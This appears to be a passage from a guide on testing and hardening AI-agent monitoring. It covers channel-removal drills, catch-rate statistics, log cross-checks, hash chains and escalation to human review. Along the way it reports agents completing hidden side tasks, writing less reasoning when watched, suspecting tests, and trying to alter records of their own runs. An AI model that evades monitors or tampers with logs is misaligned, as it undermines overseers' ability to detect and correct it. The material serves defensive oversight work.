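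Some changes happen unannounced, like the switch to an older judge in Yang's tests, so the company should also repeat a short test regularly, such as once a month.

### Running a drill with one channel removed

A drill can serve as the short test by repeating the blanking test on the whole monitoring system, including the software that collects the channels and the people who respond to alarms. In January, METR (2026) compared monitors alone in a similar way, showing them the agents' reasoning in some tests and hiding it in others. METR measured the share of runs in which the monitor missed an agent completing a hidden side task.

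The company could run its drill as follows:

1. Set up a copy of the monitoring system, so that the live agent stays under full monitoring.
2. Choose bad and harmless runs from the current version of the agent, and write down the lowest acceptable catch rate without the channel.
3. Stop the channel at its source, for instance by switching off the log collector.
4. Replay the runs and record the catch rate and false positive rate at the usual threshold.
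5. Reset the threshold to restore the usual false positive rate, and record the catch rate again.
6. Record whether the system reported the missing channel, how long that took and what the staff did.
7. Restore the channel and check that the scores return to their earlier values.

The audit described earlier measured the catch rate only at the reset threshold. A drill also needs to measure it at the usual threshold, because nobody will have adjusted the threshold when a channel fails unexpectedly.

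This drill needs few bad runs if it only has to detect severe neglect. Suppose the company removes the reasoning and requires the monitor to catch at least 18 of 30 thefts. A monitor with a true catch rate of 70% would pass about 92% of the time, and one with a true rate of 35% would pass less than 1% of the time. The full audit is still needed to measure smaller differences.

The company should repeat the drill for each channel, and then run it with channels that are present but wrong. It could supply the log from another run, cut the real log off halfway, or delete the single entry that shows the upload. These cases are harder for the system to detect than an empty field.

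Realistic tasks are important because models often suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The company should build its test tasks from real jobs, because otherwise the models' reasoning in the test may differ from their reasoning in normal use.

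### Records that expose a missing or altered channel

A monitor's score can't be relied on to show that a channel has failed, so the company should check the channels directly. For every run, it should record:

- the size of each channel, its number of entries and the times of the first and last entry
- the version of the watched model that actually answered, and the versions of the monitor, its prompt, its threshold and the log format
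- the exact input that the monitor received, after any shortening
- the monitor's score and the result of any human review

Comparing these records across channels can reveal gaps that no single channel would show. If the agent issued 40 commands and the log shows only 25 new processes, the log may have lost entries, or some commands may not have started a process. The company can learn the usual ratio of processes to commands from harmless runs and investigate large departures from it. It can also start a harmless process with a random name during each run and check that the name reaches the monitor's input. If the name is missing, part of the log did not arrive.

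The length of the reasoning is also worth tracking. A sudden drop after a model update is an easy-to-detect sign that the channel may have weakened, but a steady length doesn't guarantee that the channel is still informative, because a model can write at length without mentioning its plan.

Evidence needs stronger protection when an agent might change it deliberately. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, but that this evidence helps only if the agent can't interfere with it. Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted, and securing the systems that record and display this output as though they were critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have already tried to alter records of their own runs, although METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its own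 reasoning.

One common protection is a hash chain. The recording system calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from each log entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the recalculated hashes no longer match the originals from that point on. The company has to keep the original hashes where the agent can't write, or the agent could replace them along with the entries. A hash chain also can't detect an event that the logging system never recorded, so the company still needs the comparison with the tool calls.

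When any of these checks fails, the system should promptly hold the agent's riskier actions and send the run to a person, even if the monitor's score is low. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.
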